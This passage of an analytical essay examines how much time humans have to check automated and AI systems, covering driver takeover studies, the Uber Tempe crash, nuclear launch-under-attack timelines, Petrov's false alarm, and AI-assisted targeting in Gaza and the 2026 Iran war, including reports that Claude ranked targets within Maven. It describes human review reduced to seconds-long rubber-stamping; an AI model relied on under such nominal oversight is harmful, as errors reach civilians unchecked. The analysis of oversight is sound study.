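The figures for closed eyes and for sound each rest on five or fewer experiments. Holding a device and watching a fixed screen both take the driver's eyes off the road, yet their figures differ markedly. Zhang and colleagues cite evidence that drivers take longer to move their arms back to the wheel than to perceive and process the request. A rule that requires the car to switch off its own screen therefore does little about the delay caused by a phone in the driver's hand.

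The effect of traffic is less settled. Zhang and colleagues found that surrounding traffic slowed takeovers by about half a second, whereas *Systematic review and meta-analysis of take-over time from automated driving*, which covers 51 studies, associates heavier traffic with shorter takeover times. The results may differ because traffic gives drivers more to check but can also make the situation more urgent.

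The average reaction time is a poor basis for a deadline, because the drivers who react slowest are the ones who crash. The published averages also leave out drivers who never reacted. Only five of the 129 experiments used a real car, and drivers in a simulator know that a collision won't hurt them.

Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton measured takeover times from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds in an experiment without emergencies, according to The Irish Times' *Slow ‘takeover time’ a potential hazard in driverless cars, tests show*. EE World reports that they warn against using data on emergencies to design ordinary handovers. Under Regulation 157, a car travelling at 130 km/h would stop before a driver who needed 25.7 seconds had taken over.

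### Touching the wheel and understanding the road

Drivers can take hold of the wheel well before they know what is around them. In a simulator experiment by Christian Gold and colleagues, drivers looked up about half a second after the request to take over and had their hands on the wheel after 1.5 seconds, but checked their mirrors only after about 3 seconds. Samuel and colleagues gave drivers 4, 6, 8 or 12 seconds of warning before a place where a pedestrian might be hidden (*Minimum time to situation awareness in scenarios involving transfer of control*). Drivers needed at least 8 seconds to spot the danger as reliably as people who had been driving all along.

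In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) measured how situation awareness builds up. They showed 34 people, aged 20 to 31, animated clips of a three-lane motorway seen from the driver's seat. Each clip lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds and included four or six other cars. Afterwards, the participants placed the cars on a top-down view of the road and marked whether each was slower than, faster than or as fast as their own.

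Different kinds of knowledge took different amounts of time:

- Participants placed cars in the correct lanes about as well after 3 seconds as after 20.
- They judged the number of cars about as well after 7 seconds as after 20.
- Their errors in the cars' positions stopped shrinking at about 12 seconds.
- Their judgements of relative speed were still improving between 12 and 20 seconds.

ARI uses research on drivers to support a minimum decision time for weapons. It writes that people need at least about three seconds to build even minimal awareness and gain little after about seven. These numbers are similar to the results of Lu and colleagues, but that experiment only partly supports them.

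In a pilot study, seven people pressed a key when they felt they could safely take over. None did so in less than 3 seconds, and 12 seconds was generally enough. These times show when people felt ready, not when they began to understand the scene. In the main experiment, participants needed 3 seconds to learn the lanes, so they had learned something useful by then.

Lu, Happee and de Winter (2020) also write that, according to earlier research, visually distracted drivers need about seven seconds to regain awareness. But in the 2017 experiment, participants' counts of the cars hardly improved between 3 and 7 seconds and improved more between 7 and 12. The standardised effects were 0.11 and 0.59, where 1 means the average improvement equalled its standard deviation across participants. The clips showed different traffic, which may explain some of this unevenness, but the results do not fit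 a steady gain that ends at seven seconds.

To brake for an obstacle, a driver mostly needs to see the road ahead, but to change lanes safely she also needs to know where the cars behind her are and how fast they are approaching, which takes longer to find out. After five seconds, she may therefore know enough to brake sensibly but not to swerve, even though both are still physically possible.

A real driver may need more time than these estimates suggest, because the participants were watching from the start and did not have to put down a phone first. She may also need less, because she can often ignore some of the cars around her. Participants' ratings of whether they had enough time did not correlate significantly with their accuracy, so a driver's feeling of being ready is weak evidence that she is ready.

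### Drivers who had time and still crashed

More time does not help a driver who doesn't realise she has to act. Trent Victor and colleagues at Volvo Cars and elsewhere showed this in three test-track experiments with 106 drivers (*Automation Expectation Mismatch*, 2018). The drivers supervised a highly reliable level 2 system for 30 minutes. Then the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a rubbish bag, which the drivers had to avoid themselves.

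Twenty-one of the 76 drivers (28 per cent) hit the object while looking at it. They had been told about the system's limits and their duty to supervise it, and reminders had kept their eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. With a sample of this size, the true rate could plausibly be between 19 and 39 per cent. The other 55 drivers avoided the object, which suggests that a driver who understood what was happening had enough time to do so.

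Victor and colleagues attribute the crashes to a mismatch between what the drivers expected and what the system could do. After the car had driven for half an hour without a mistake, some drivers assumed that it would deal with the obstacle, or were unsure whether it would. In terms of the model, these drivers had noticed the obstacle but never completed their orientation, because they did not understand that they had a decision to make.

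The Straits Times column *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* mentions the experiment alongside examples of automation bias. The term fits the experiment loosely, since the car recommended nothing and its driver took its steady course as a sign that all was well. An explicit request to take over seems to make a large difference. When researchers later tested a more automated mode that issued such a request before the same kind of event, none of the drivers crashed.

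A car might also be able to identify drivers at risk before anything goes wrong. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (2019) analysed the complete drives of 54 of the Volvo participants and found three patterns of behaviour before the conflict that could help predict who would crash. If this works on ordinary roads, the car could warn these drivers or end the automated mode well before they face an obstacle.

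### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an automated test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo XC90 fitted with a driving system developed by Uber's self-driving unit. The system was supposed to do all the driving on a mapped route, while a human operator watched the road and took over in an emergency.

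The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash in NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*. NTSB reconstructed the last seconds from the car's data and cameras:

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 6 | The operator looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
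| 5.2 | The system reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object |
| 4.2 | It reclassifies her as a vehicle |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Its classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | It classifies her as an unknown object, partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classifies her as a bicycle in the car's path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
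| 1 | The operator looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 | The suppression ends, and an alert sounds |
| 0.02 | The operator starts to steer |

The system had more than five seconds of data about the pedestrian, but each time it changed her classification, it discarded her earlier positions, so it often treated her as a new, stationary object. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because its design did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

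Uber added the one-second pause because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. In an emergency, the system held off braking for a second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over, but it did not alert her when the pause began. After the pause, it would brake hard only if it could still avoid the collision within its braking limits. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow down gradually, so the default in the most dangerous situations was to keep going with little braking.

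When the pause began, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian, by a rough calculation from its recorded speeds. The police estimate of how hard it could have braked on that road implies a stopping distance of about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to build up force, so the car might still have hit her, but far more slowly than the actual 63 km/h.

The alert left the operator 0.2 seconds, less than a tenth of the average takeover time in urgent experiments, so no operator could have prevented the crash by responding to it. But an attentive operator could have acted without waiting for the alert. A driver who starts braking 1.5 seconds after noticing the pedestrian would have needed about 52 metres to stop, and so would have had to notice her about 2.6 seconds before impact. She becomes visible in the car's video only about 2 seconds before impact, but NTSB investigators who visited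 the site at night found visibility considerably better than the video suggests.

The operator was looking down at that moment. According to phone records, she was streaming a television show. She had looked towards the bottom of the console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads. She was supposed to keep her hands near the wheel and her foot near the brake, but she had already driven the same route in automated mode 73 times. The NTSB also faulted Uber, which rarely checked its recordings of operators and had removed a second operator from the car.

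The car also had Volvo's automatic emergency braking, which did not depend on the operator or on Uber's software. But it switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars might have interfered with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movements with its braking system on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 16 km/h in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, and Volvo was testing its own product, so the real benefit may have been smaller.

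Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber, but the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years of probation. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish, whom the Straits Times column quotes, calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", because she absorbs the blame when a complex system fails. The term only partly fits the Tempe crash, since the operator could have watched the road. But she did not choose the one-second pause or switch off the emergency brakes.

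After the crash, Uber put a second operator back in its test cars and began monitoring operators' attention in real time. It also changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when it can no longer avoid a collision.

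## Nuclear warning and the menu of responses

A car can stop by itself if the driver ignores a takeover request. Only the president can authorise the use of US nuclear weapons, so the United States does not fire if the president does not respond to a warning of incoming nuclear missiles. This approval design sets no limit on how long the president may think. The deadline comes from *launch under attack*, the option of firing land-based missiles after the enemy has launched but before its warheads can destroy them.

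### From launch to impact

Missiles fired from Russia would reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and missiles from submarines near the US coast might need half that, according to the Congressional Research Service (CRS), which does research for Congress. The nuclear-command expert Bruce Blair (2019), in *The U.S. Nuclear Launch Decision Process*, divided the half-hour into these steps:

| Minutes after launch | Event |
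|---|---|
| 1 | A US satellite detects the missile's hot exhaust |
| 4 | Early-warning teams report how confident they are that the threat is real |
| 4 to 9 | If confidence is medium or high, staff notify the president and connect advisers |
| 9 to 10 | The head of Strategic Command, which is responsible for the nuclear forces, briefs the president |
| 10 to 15 | Ground radars detect the missiles in mid-flight |
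| 10 to 17 | The president deliberates |
| 17 to 22 | The president gives the order, the Pentagon transmits it and the crews authenticate it |
| 22 to 27 | US land-based missiles leave their silos |
| 27 to 30 | The first Russian warheads explode |
| 35 to 40 | US submarines begin to fire |

The president therefore has seven minutes:

time to impact − warning and briefing − ordering and firing = 27 − 10 − 10 = 7

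Other estimates range from two minutes to almost ten. CRS cites analysts who put the figure at less than 10 minutes, and Blair said roughly six in *Princeton Alumni Weekly*'s *Q&A*. In *Is Launch Under Attack Feasible?*, the arms-control researcher Jeffrey Lewis subtracts the time needed to establish that the attack is real and the time to launch, which leaves the president "at best 2-3 minutes". The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) gives a maximum of 18 to 28 minutes, but this includes detection and briefing because NTI subtracts only the launch time, which it puts at 2 minutes for land-based missiles and 12 for submarines.

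Assumptions about how long a launch takes can considerably change how much time the president has to decide. Blair's timeline allows five minutes between the president's order and the first launch, but the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) quotes him as saying that land-based missiles would fire in two. The shorter figure would give the president about three more minutes.

Blair also assumes that staff can reach the president within minutes. If a missile from a nearby submarine arrives after 15 minutes, his steps leave the president no time to decide, because the briefing ends at minute 10 and the first US launch comes five minutes after the order.

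### A list written in advance

A military aide who stays close to the president carries a satchel that reportedly contains a book of prepared war plans. According to CRS, the president can choose one of these or, if time permits, ask Strategic Command for an alternative. Seven minutes is hardly enough time for an alternative, so the attacks the president can order quickly are those that planners settled on beforehand, when they had months to work. This planning is prior control, but it also makes the president dependent on the planners' list.

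In Blair's timeline, the head of Strategic Command has about a minute to explain the threat, describe the options and their consequences (mainly civilian casualties in Russia), and recommend a response. Other senior advisers sometimes fail to join the call in time, and those who join only listen unless the president asks for their views. If a president needs three minutes to understand the situation and two to weigh each option, seven minutes are enough for two options, probably including the recommended one.

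The president can always wait, but the list of responses may not include waiting. CRS notes that some analysts stress that the president may need an explicit option to delay a response. Listing that option beside the attack plans would make it harder to overlook.

In *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment*, a study Congress required from the Pentagon, Chambers, Warden and colleagues (2019) looked for ways to relieve the time pressure. They found that most of the people likely to take part in a decision to use nuclear weapons had little experience of the process, and proposed regular exercises and a crisis handbook. Both measures would reduce the time needed to decide, but would not lengthen the decision window.

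### Weapons that can wait

A missile's flight time is a case of inherent time scarcity, but the deadline at minute 17 also depends on where a country keeps its weapons. Land-based US missiles stand in fixed silos, while submarines on patrol are very hard to find and bombers can take off if the warning comes early enough. A president who lets minute 17 pass may lose the silo missiles but can still order the submarines to fire. In Blair's timeline, the submarines start firing only after the first Russian warheads have exploded, even if the president gives the order by minute 17.

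In the model's terms, the full-choice period ends at minute 17, but the decision window stays open as long as the submarines survive and someone with authority can reach them. Doubt about whether anyone with authority could reach them also creates pressure to act early. The Carnegie Endowment (2019) warns that if the president died before acting, getting a usable decision from a successor would be very difficult.

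Chambers and colleagues therefore recommend protecting the command network as well as the weapons. Making land-based missiles mobile would also gain time. The Obama administration considered a mobile missile for this reason, but chose to replace the existing silo missiles instead.

### For and against launch under attack

The US military took an early interest in firing on warning. A declassified 1968 Strategic Air Command history, published by the National Security Archive (2019), called it "the best military answer" to possible submarine attacks on US missile fields. Under Presidents Carter and Reagan, the government wrote the option into its nuclear war plan.

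Chambers and colleagues want to keep the option to launch silo missiles on warning of an attack. They argue that Russia would be more optimistic about a first strike if it could count on destroying these missiles on the ground. They also endorse a 2010 Pentagon review that rejected taking the missiles off alert, because an enemy in a crisis would then have a reason to attack before they were back on alert. CRS adds the argument that the president doesn't have to use the option and can still wait for more information.

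Critics reply that the option makes a catastrophic mistake possible. A president who could not launch within half an hour would have to wait for better information, and would find out that an alarm was false when no warheads arrived.

According to Chambers and colleagues, staff recognised every past false missile warning before it reached the point of a presidential decision. In 1979 the US warning system displayed a test scenario of a Soviet attack, and in 1980 a faulty computer chip made it show another false attack. This record is reassuring but rests on few serious false alarms. Even if staff had caught 20 out of 20, for example, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 14 per cent.

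The disagreement is largely about how much the silo missiles add to deterrence when the submarines would survive anyway. Chambers and colleagues themselves write that Russia would almost certainly be unable to destroy a large portion of US nuclear forces unless it became much better at tracking submarines. A surprise attack would then be a terrible gamble for Russia even if the US never launched a silo missile, so the added benefit of launch under attack seems small. But a mistaken launch could start a nuclear war, and nobody could call the missiles back. The case for waiting is therefore stronger, provided that the submarines and the command network would survive.

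### The false alarm of September 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in command of a bunker south of Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet satellites. *False alarm, nuclear danger* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2000) explains that ground radars gave Soviet leaders as much as 15 minutes' warning, and that the Soviet Union had added the satellites to its command system in 1983 to extend this to perhaps 30. The system did not use machine learning.

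It falsely reported one launch from the United States, then four more. Forden and colleagues think that high clouds above a missile base in Montana reflected sunlight into a satellite's infrared sensor, where it looked like missile exhaust.

Petrov had to decide whether the warning was valid. If it was, his centre would forward it to the main early-warning command centre. He believed that the United States would start a war only with a massive attack, and the warning showed only five missiles. According to RFE/RL, he also distrusted the new system and noticed that ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The lack of radar confirmation was weaker evidence than it sounds, because the radars could see missiles only about halfway through their flight and would have shown nothing in the first minutes of a real attack either.

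His main argument was sensible, but it worked partly because the error was small. If the clouds had produced 50 signals instead of five, the same argument would have made the alarm more believable. Relying on it would also be less safe today, because US planners now take limited nuclear attacks seriously. But an attack by five missiles would threaten few silos, so waiting would make sense even if the missiles were real.

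It is uncertain how much depended on Petrov. RFE/RL writes that his orders were to pass the warning up the chain of command and that he did not. But according to *Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Peace Magazine, 2000), Petrov told a reporter that an alert had already gone automatically to the general staff. *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon* (Korducki, 2025) reports Podvig's view that Petrov could neither stop a launch nor approve one. There were at least three levels of command above his bunker, and officers there might have recognised the false alarm themselves. The Soviet leadership might also have waited for nuclear explosions on its own territory before firing. Petrov's judgement probably mattered as advice to his superiors, a smaller role than the popular story gives him.

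Petrov believed the investigators tried to make him a scapegoat for a flawed system. According to the National Security Archive, he was reprimanded for errors in the logbook, not for failing to report the alert. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently assigned another satellite to watch the US missile fields from a different angle, so that sunlight could not trigger false alarms from both at once. The United States requires confirmation from two sources that work on different physical principles, such as infrared satellites and radar.

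### Would AI buy time?

The Soviet satellites were supposed to add 15 minutes of warning, but in 1983 they gave a false alarm. Supporters of AI in early warning expect it to analyse sensor data faster and with fewer errors, which would leave more of the half-hour for the decision.

Amoroso and colleagues reply that checking the AI's output may use up the time gained, for three reasons. A system that is highly accurate on average can still report an attack that isn't happening. Machine learning is prone to some errors that a human observer would easily avoid. And because such systems are often opaque, people may need extra time to find out why one raised the alarm.

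As with Patriot, even a very low error rate matters when a system examines many events. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* reports that about 1,500 to 2,000 events a year led US warning centres to hold a conference call in 1979 and 1980 (the 2023 article adds that the centres judged fewer than 100 a year potentially threatening to North America). If an AI system examined 2,000 such events a year and wrongly reported an attack in one out of 10,000, it would raise a false alarm about every five years.

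Whether AI gains time overall depends on two quantities. Let *g* be the minutes saved by faster detection and *c* the extra minutes needed to check the AI's output, compared with checking today's system. Starting from Blair's seven minutes:

time to decide = 7 + *g* − *c*

Suppose AI lets the early-warning teams report at minute 2 instead of minute 4, and every later step up to the briefing also happens two minutes sooner. The president then has eight minutes if the check takes one extra minute, but only five if it takes four extra minutes, which is less than without AI. In Blair's timeline, only three minutes pass between the satellite's detection and the first report, so even instant analysis could not make up for more than three extra minutes of checking. Chambers and colleagues likewise estimate that a perfect detection system would gain "only additional seconds or minutes".

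Analysts could check the AI's output while the president and the advisers are being connected, instead of making everyone wait for the check to finish, as the formula assumes. Connecting them takes up to five minutes and the check could take four, so the check would cause no delay and the president would keep the two minutes. But staff would alert the president to more false alarms.

People can also sometimes check an opaque system without understanding how it works. Petrov questioned the alarm because the reported attack made no sense, and radar can test a satellite warning without anyone examining the satellite's software. But radar confirmation takes time, and AI cannot make a missile come into view sooner. In the example, the president would gain two minutes by starting to deliberate at minute 8, but the most useful evidence, from radar, would still not arrive before minute 10.

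Amoroso and colleagues are therefore right that faster detection would probably gain little time, although checking the warning need not use up all of it. AI might save more time before any launch. Chambers and colleagues suggest looking for signs that an enemy is preparing a nuclear attack, so that advisers can start work earlier. They don't propose AI for this, but it could help analysts search large amounts of intelligence. A false alarm at that stage would set off unnecessary planning and could raise tensions, but it would be far less dangerous than a mistaken report of missiles in flight.

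### Promises of human control

In November 2024, Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons. In October 2025, the United States restated a commitment it had made alongside Britain and France to keep a "human in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and executing the president's decisions on nuclear use. A senior US defence official told The Washington Post in February 2026 that humans would remain involved in every decision on whether to use nuclear weapons, and that the department was not considering giving this decision to AI.

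Congress also stated in the defence act for 2025 that AI must not compromise nuclear safeguards or the principle that carrying out the president's decision requires positive human action. However, the section is titled as a "sense of Congress", which normally expresses an opinion and is not binding.

These commitments are against letting a computer decide to launch, but they still allow many kinds of AI advice. Amoroso and colleagues note that nuclear states have not ruled out using AI to identify launches, detect preparations or select responses. The US wording is stricter than a promise about the final decision alone, because it also covers actions that inform the president. But an analyst who looks at an AI assessment for three seconds and passes it on could still count as a human in the loop.

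None of these statements sets a minimum time for checking or says whether AI may rank the president's options. The United States is replacing many parts of its nuclear command network, which by some estimates includes 250 systems, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). It could build its answers to both questions into the new equipment.

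## Target lists in Gaza and in the 2026 Iran war

A president under nuclear attack has only minutes because missiles fly fast. A building on a list of bombing targets will usually still be there tomorrow, but the people who check the list can run out of time simply because it is long. On average:

time per target = number of reviewers × hours each works ÷ number of targets

Ten reviewers who work eight hours each have 80 hours in total, which is two hours for each of 40 targets but six minutes for each of 800. If several people have to approve a target in turn, the person with the least time per target sets the limit. A commander who works 12 hours and has to approve 100 strikes has about seven minutes for each, however many analysts prepared them.

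The military largely creates this time scarcity itself, because it decides how many targets to list, how many people check them and when to strike. Software that proposes targets can make the list much longer. Israel has used such software in Gaza, and the United States in Iran. Unlike Patriot and TCAS, this software relies on machine learning.

### The Gospel and Lavender

Israel began bombing Gaza after Hamas-led militants killed around 1,200 people in Israel on 7 October 2023. Two programs helped the Israel Defense Forces (IDF) find targets. The Gospel, *Habsora* in Hebrew, suggests buildings to attack. Lavender, according to press reports, rates how likely each person is to belong to an armed group.

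Most of what the public knows about their use comes from two investigations by the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. *‘A mass assassination factory’*, published by +972 Magazine in November 2023, draws on interviews with seven current and former members of Israeli intelligence. One, who had worked in the army's target division, said there was "no time to delve deep into the target" and that superiors judged the staff by how many targets they produced.

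The best-known figure in that article is a rise from 50 targets a year to 100 a day. Amoroso and colleagues attribute it to undisclosed sources, but it comes from Aviv Kochavi, a former IDF chief of staff, who gave it on the record to the Israeli news site Ynet. He was comparing an 11-day operation in 2021 with times when the army had created 50 targets in a year.

Producing 100 targets a day does not necessarily mean that anyone rushed. Kochavi also said that the target division had hundreds of officers and soldiers. If 200 of them (an invented but plausible number) worked eight hours a day, they could spend a combined 16 working hours on each target. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, the IDF attacked 15,000 targets, or about 429 a day. At that rate, the same 200 people would have had less than four working hours per target for all the work, including the final check.

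The evidence of haste is stronger for Lavender. Six intelligence officers who had used AI to generate targets in the war spoke to the reporters for +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024). They described this procedure for suspected junior militants:

1. Lavender gave almost everyone in Gaza a rating from 1 to 100, based on how closely their data resembled those of known militants. Officers set the rating above which a person became a potential target.
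2. An officer checked that the person was a man, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks.
3. Tracking software, including a program called Where's Daddy?, alerted an officer when the man entered his family's home.
4. Officers compared the expected number of civilian deaths with a fixed limit, which two sources put at 15 or 20 for each junior militant in the first weeks.
5. The air force bombed the house.

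At its peak, the list contained 37,000 people. By about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff had checked several hundred of the people Lavender had listed by hand and found 90 per cent correct. The army then allowed officers to adopt the list without examining the underlying intelligence. A senior officer, identified in the article as B., said he spent 20 seconds on each target and had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval".

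The sources disagree about how long this lasted. One said the army stopped the mass bombing of junior militants after the first week or two to save bombs, which is hard to reconcile with an approval that came two weeks into the war. Another said the loose limits on civilian deaths applied for most of his service. The sources said the army had ended the practice by April 2024.

### Why the check took 20 seconds

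B. said he checked dozens of targets a day. An eight-hour shift would allow almost ten minutes for each of 50 targets, so the number of targets alone cannot explain why he spent only 20 seconds on each. He presumably had other work, but the main reason seems to be that the army did not ask for longer checks. Another officer said that for a junior militant "you don't want to invest manpower and time in it".

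Checking all 37,000 people on the list for 20 seconds each takes about 206 hours. Ten minutes each would take about 6,170 hours, which 100 analysts could complete in eight working days. Before the war, officers had to cross-check the evidence against each person, which the sources call a complex and lengthy process. If that took eight hours per person, the same 100 analysts would need about a year. With that many analysts, the army could therefore have done a brief but real check of everyone on the list, or used the old procedure for a much shorter list.

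More time would not have helped B. as long as he only had to check whether the target was male. He said Lavender's most common mistake occurred when a militant had given his phone to a son, an older brother or some other man. An officer who listened to that man's voice for an hour would still have approved him, because he was male. The model of the decision window assumes that a person uses evaluation time to judge whether an action is right, but the army had replaced that judgement with a much easier check.

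If the 10 per cent error rate applied to the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants. The true number could be higher, because the rate comes from a sample taken at one point, before officers changed the threshold. B. said that on days with too few targets, "we attacked at a lower threshold", and Lavender then began to mark police officers and civil defence workers. He attributed this to pressure from above: "Bring us more targets." The threshold was a weak form of prior control, because officers could lower it whenever the list ran short.

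The tracking step also created a waiting period in which an army analyst could have examined the evidence against a man, since he could be on the list for days before he went home. Officers could confirm that he was at home only by checking shortly before the strike. According to +972 Magazine, they sometimes did not check, and bombs hit houses that the target had already left.

### The Israeli military's reply

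The IDF (2024) rejects this account in *The IDF's Use of Data Technologies in Intelligence Processing*, last updated on 19 October 2026, and writes that "the identification of targets for strike is always done by the analyst". Its rules require an analyst to examine each suggestion from the Gospel independently, an intelligence officer to approve the target, and a commander to decide whether to strike. They also require a separate assessment of civilian harm for each strike.

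The IDF told *The Guardian* that Lavender is "simply a database whose purpose is to cross-reference intelligence sources" and "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The IDF also denied using an AI system that "tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist".

That last denial is hard to believe. Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024) describes a February 2023 lecture in which the head of AI at Unit 8200, Israel's signals-intelligence unit, presented a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists". Human Rights Watch believes this was Lavender or a tool built on the same technology. According to *The Jerusalem Post*, three people familiar with the systems told *The Washington Post* that Lavender scores people and that such estimates feed into the Gospel.

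Human Rights Watch also confirmed that the Israeli military uses a tool that does what Where's Daddy? reportedly does. It could not document when and where the military used any of these tools, or how far officers combined them with other intelligence. The claims about the 20 seconds, the 10 per cent and the pressure for more targets still depend on +972 Magazine's anonymous sources. These officers had first-hand experience and said things that reflect badly on themselves, which makes them more credible, but outsiders cannot check their accounts. *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, published by the British defence research institute RUSI, concludes that checking them would require full access to the systems.

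The two accounts are partly compatible, because much of the IDF's statement describes what its rules require, and officers under pressure may not have followed them. But the accounts contradict each other on some points. The IDF says its procedures do not permit strikes by category without individual assessments, while the sources say superiors gave them a fixed number of permissible civilian deaths for every junior militant.

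David Omand, a former head of the British intelligence agency GCHQ, warned against assuming too much about the software. If things are going wrong in Gaza, he said in The National's *Israel’s AI targeting of Gaza criticised for potential analytical errors* (2024), "it's because human beings have the wrong rules". The sources' account largely supports him. People chose to target junior militants at home, accepted the error rate and set the limit on civilian deaths. But they could hardly have applied these rules to 37,000 people without software to produce the list.

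### Maven and Claude in the Iran war

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. US forces used the Maven Smart System, a platform built by the data company Palantir. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, Maven combines satellite images, drone video, radar and other intelligence on one map, and image-recognition software marks possible targets. Maven is an approval design, in which a user can select a target, compare the distance, fuel and time to strike for the aircraft or missiles that could hit it, and order the attack from the same screen.

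Claude, Anthropic's language model, let users question Maven in ordinary language. According to CSIS, language models can also find patterns in thousands of detections and help analysts develop courses of action. Press reports describe a larger role for the software in Iran. The Decoder's *US military uses Anthropic’s Claude for AI-driven strike planning in Iran war* cites *The Washington Post*, which reported that the system suggested hundreds of targets, supplied their coordinates and ranked them by importance. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) reports that Claude itself ranked the targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes.

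Claude's presence in Maven is well documented, but its role in selecting any particular target is not. The reports often use "the system" to mean Maven and Claude together, and *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) notes that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance. During the same months, Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon because it refused to drop its ban on using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A ban on fully autonomous weapons does not cover a system in which a person orders each strike, even if that person spends very little time on the decision.

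US Central Command, which ran the campaign, counted about 1,000 targets struck on the first day, according to Vision of Humanity's *How AI is rewriting the rules of modern warfare*. CSIS puts the number at more than 1,000 and calls it a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. Pigman reports that after three weeks the pace had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day. Klare's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. That averages about 342 a day.

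War on the Rocks, a website on defence policy, calculates that 1,000 strikes in 24 hours leave roughly 86 seconds for each decision. That would be the review time only if one person approved all the targets, one after another, without sleeping, and had seen none of them before the war began. Nobody has published how many people reviewed the targets or for how long. In a hypothetical case where 50 reviewers worked 12 hours a day for the three days before the attack, they would have 1,800 hours, or almost two hours per target. Reviewing targets that were later rejected would leave less time for each, but ten targets on one air base may need only one check that the base is still in use.

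Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, said in March that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot and when. He also said that advanced AI can finish in seconds some work that once took hours or days, according to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ. Both statements can be true, but neither shows how long people took to make the final decisions.

### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026) reports that they killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. The Pentagon investigated but had not published its findings by 23 October, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). The findings are known only through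 officials who spoke to reporters anonymously.

The school stood on land that was once part of an Iranian Revolutionary Guards compound. Satellite images show that a wall went up between the school and the compound at some point from 2013 to 2016, Military Times reports. According to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, an intelligence analyst noticed changes at the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. Seven years later, the targeting database still listed the site as military.

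The officials told the Los Angeles Times that the Trump administration's demand for an overwhelming assault had shortened the time for finalising targets. The Pentagon had also cut the units that work to protect civilians, and those units never reviewed the site. Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*, which summarises a Bloomberg report, reports that some Central Command staff relied on Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

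If Palantir is right about what Maven was supposed to do, the staff took the absence of a warning to mean that someone or something had checked. Some drivers in Volvo's experiment had trusted their car in a similar way. The Bloomberg report says that after the strike, Palantir built tools that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag anything that might disqualify it.

More time would not necessarily have saved the school. The database listed the site as military, and a reviewer could have studied the entry for an hour without discovering the error. The reviewers most needed a source of information other than the database. They could have seen the wall and a playground in a recent satellite image, perhaps within minutes, and the school had its own website. Time pressure may well explain why nobody consulted another source, but this is an inference, since no published account describes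 what the reviewers did or how long they took.

It is also unclear how the school got on the list. EconoTimes, citing Bloomberg, writes that Maven recommended the site. According to Klare, officials told *The New York Times* in March that the error was probably human and not the result of new technology. Both accounts could be true, because Maven could have recommended the site based on a record that people had failed to update. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* notes that nothing published so far shows that an AI system decided on its own to attack the school. Retired US general David Petraeus believes that a person made the final decision. A more useful question is whether a human had verified that the target was accurate, which more than 120 Democrats in the House of Representatives asked the Pentagon in March.

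A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in September that it had reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, because it was an indiscriminate attack. The finding is not binding, and the United States has not publicly accepted responsibility.

### Does rapid approval break the duty to take precautions?

The laws of war require attackers to distinguish between military targets and civilians and to take all feasible precautions to spare civilians, including doing everything feasible to verify a target before attacking it. The rules set no fixed time for verification. "Feasible" means practically possible in the circumstances, including military ones, so a crew under missile attack is required to check less than a planner who has a week.

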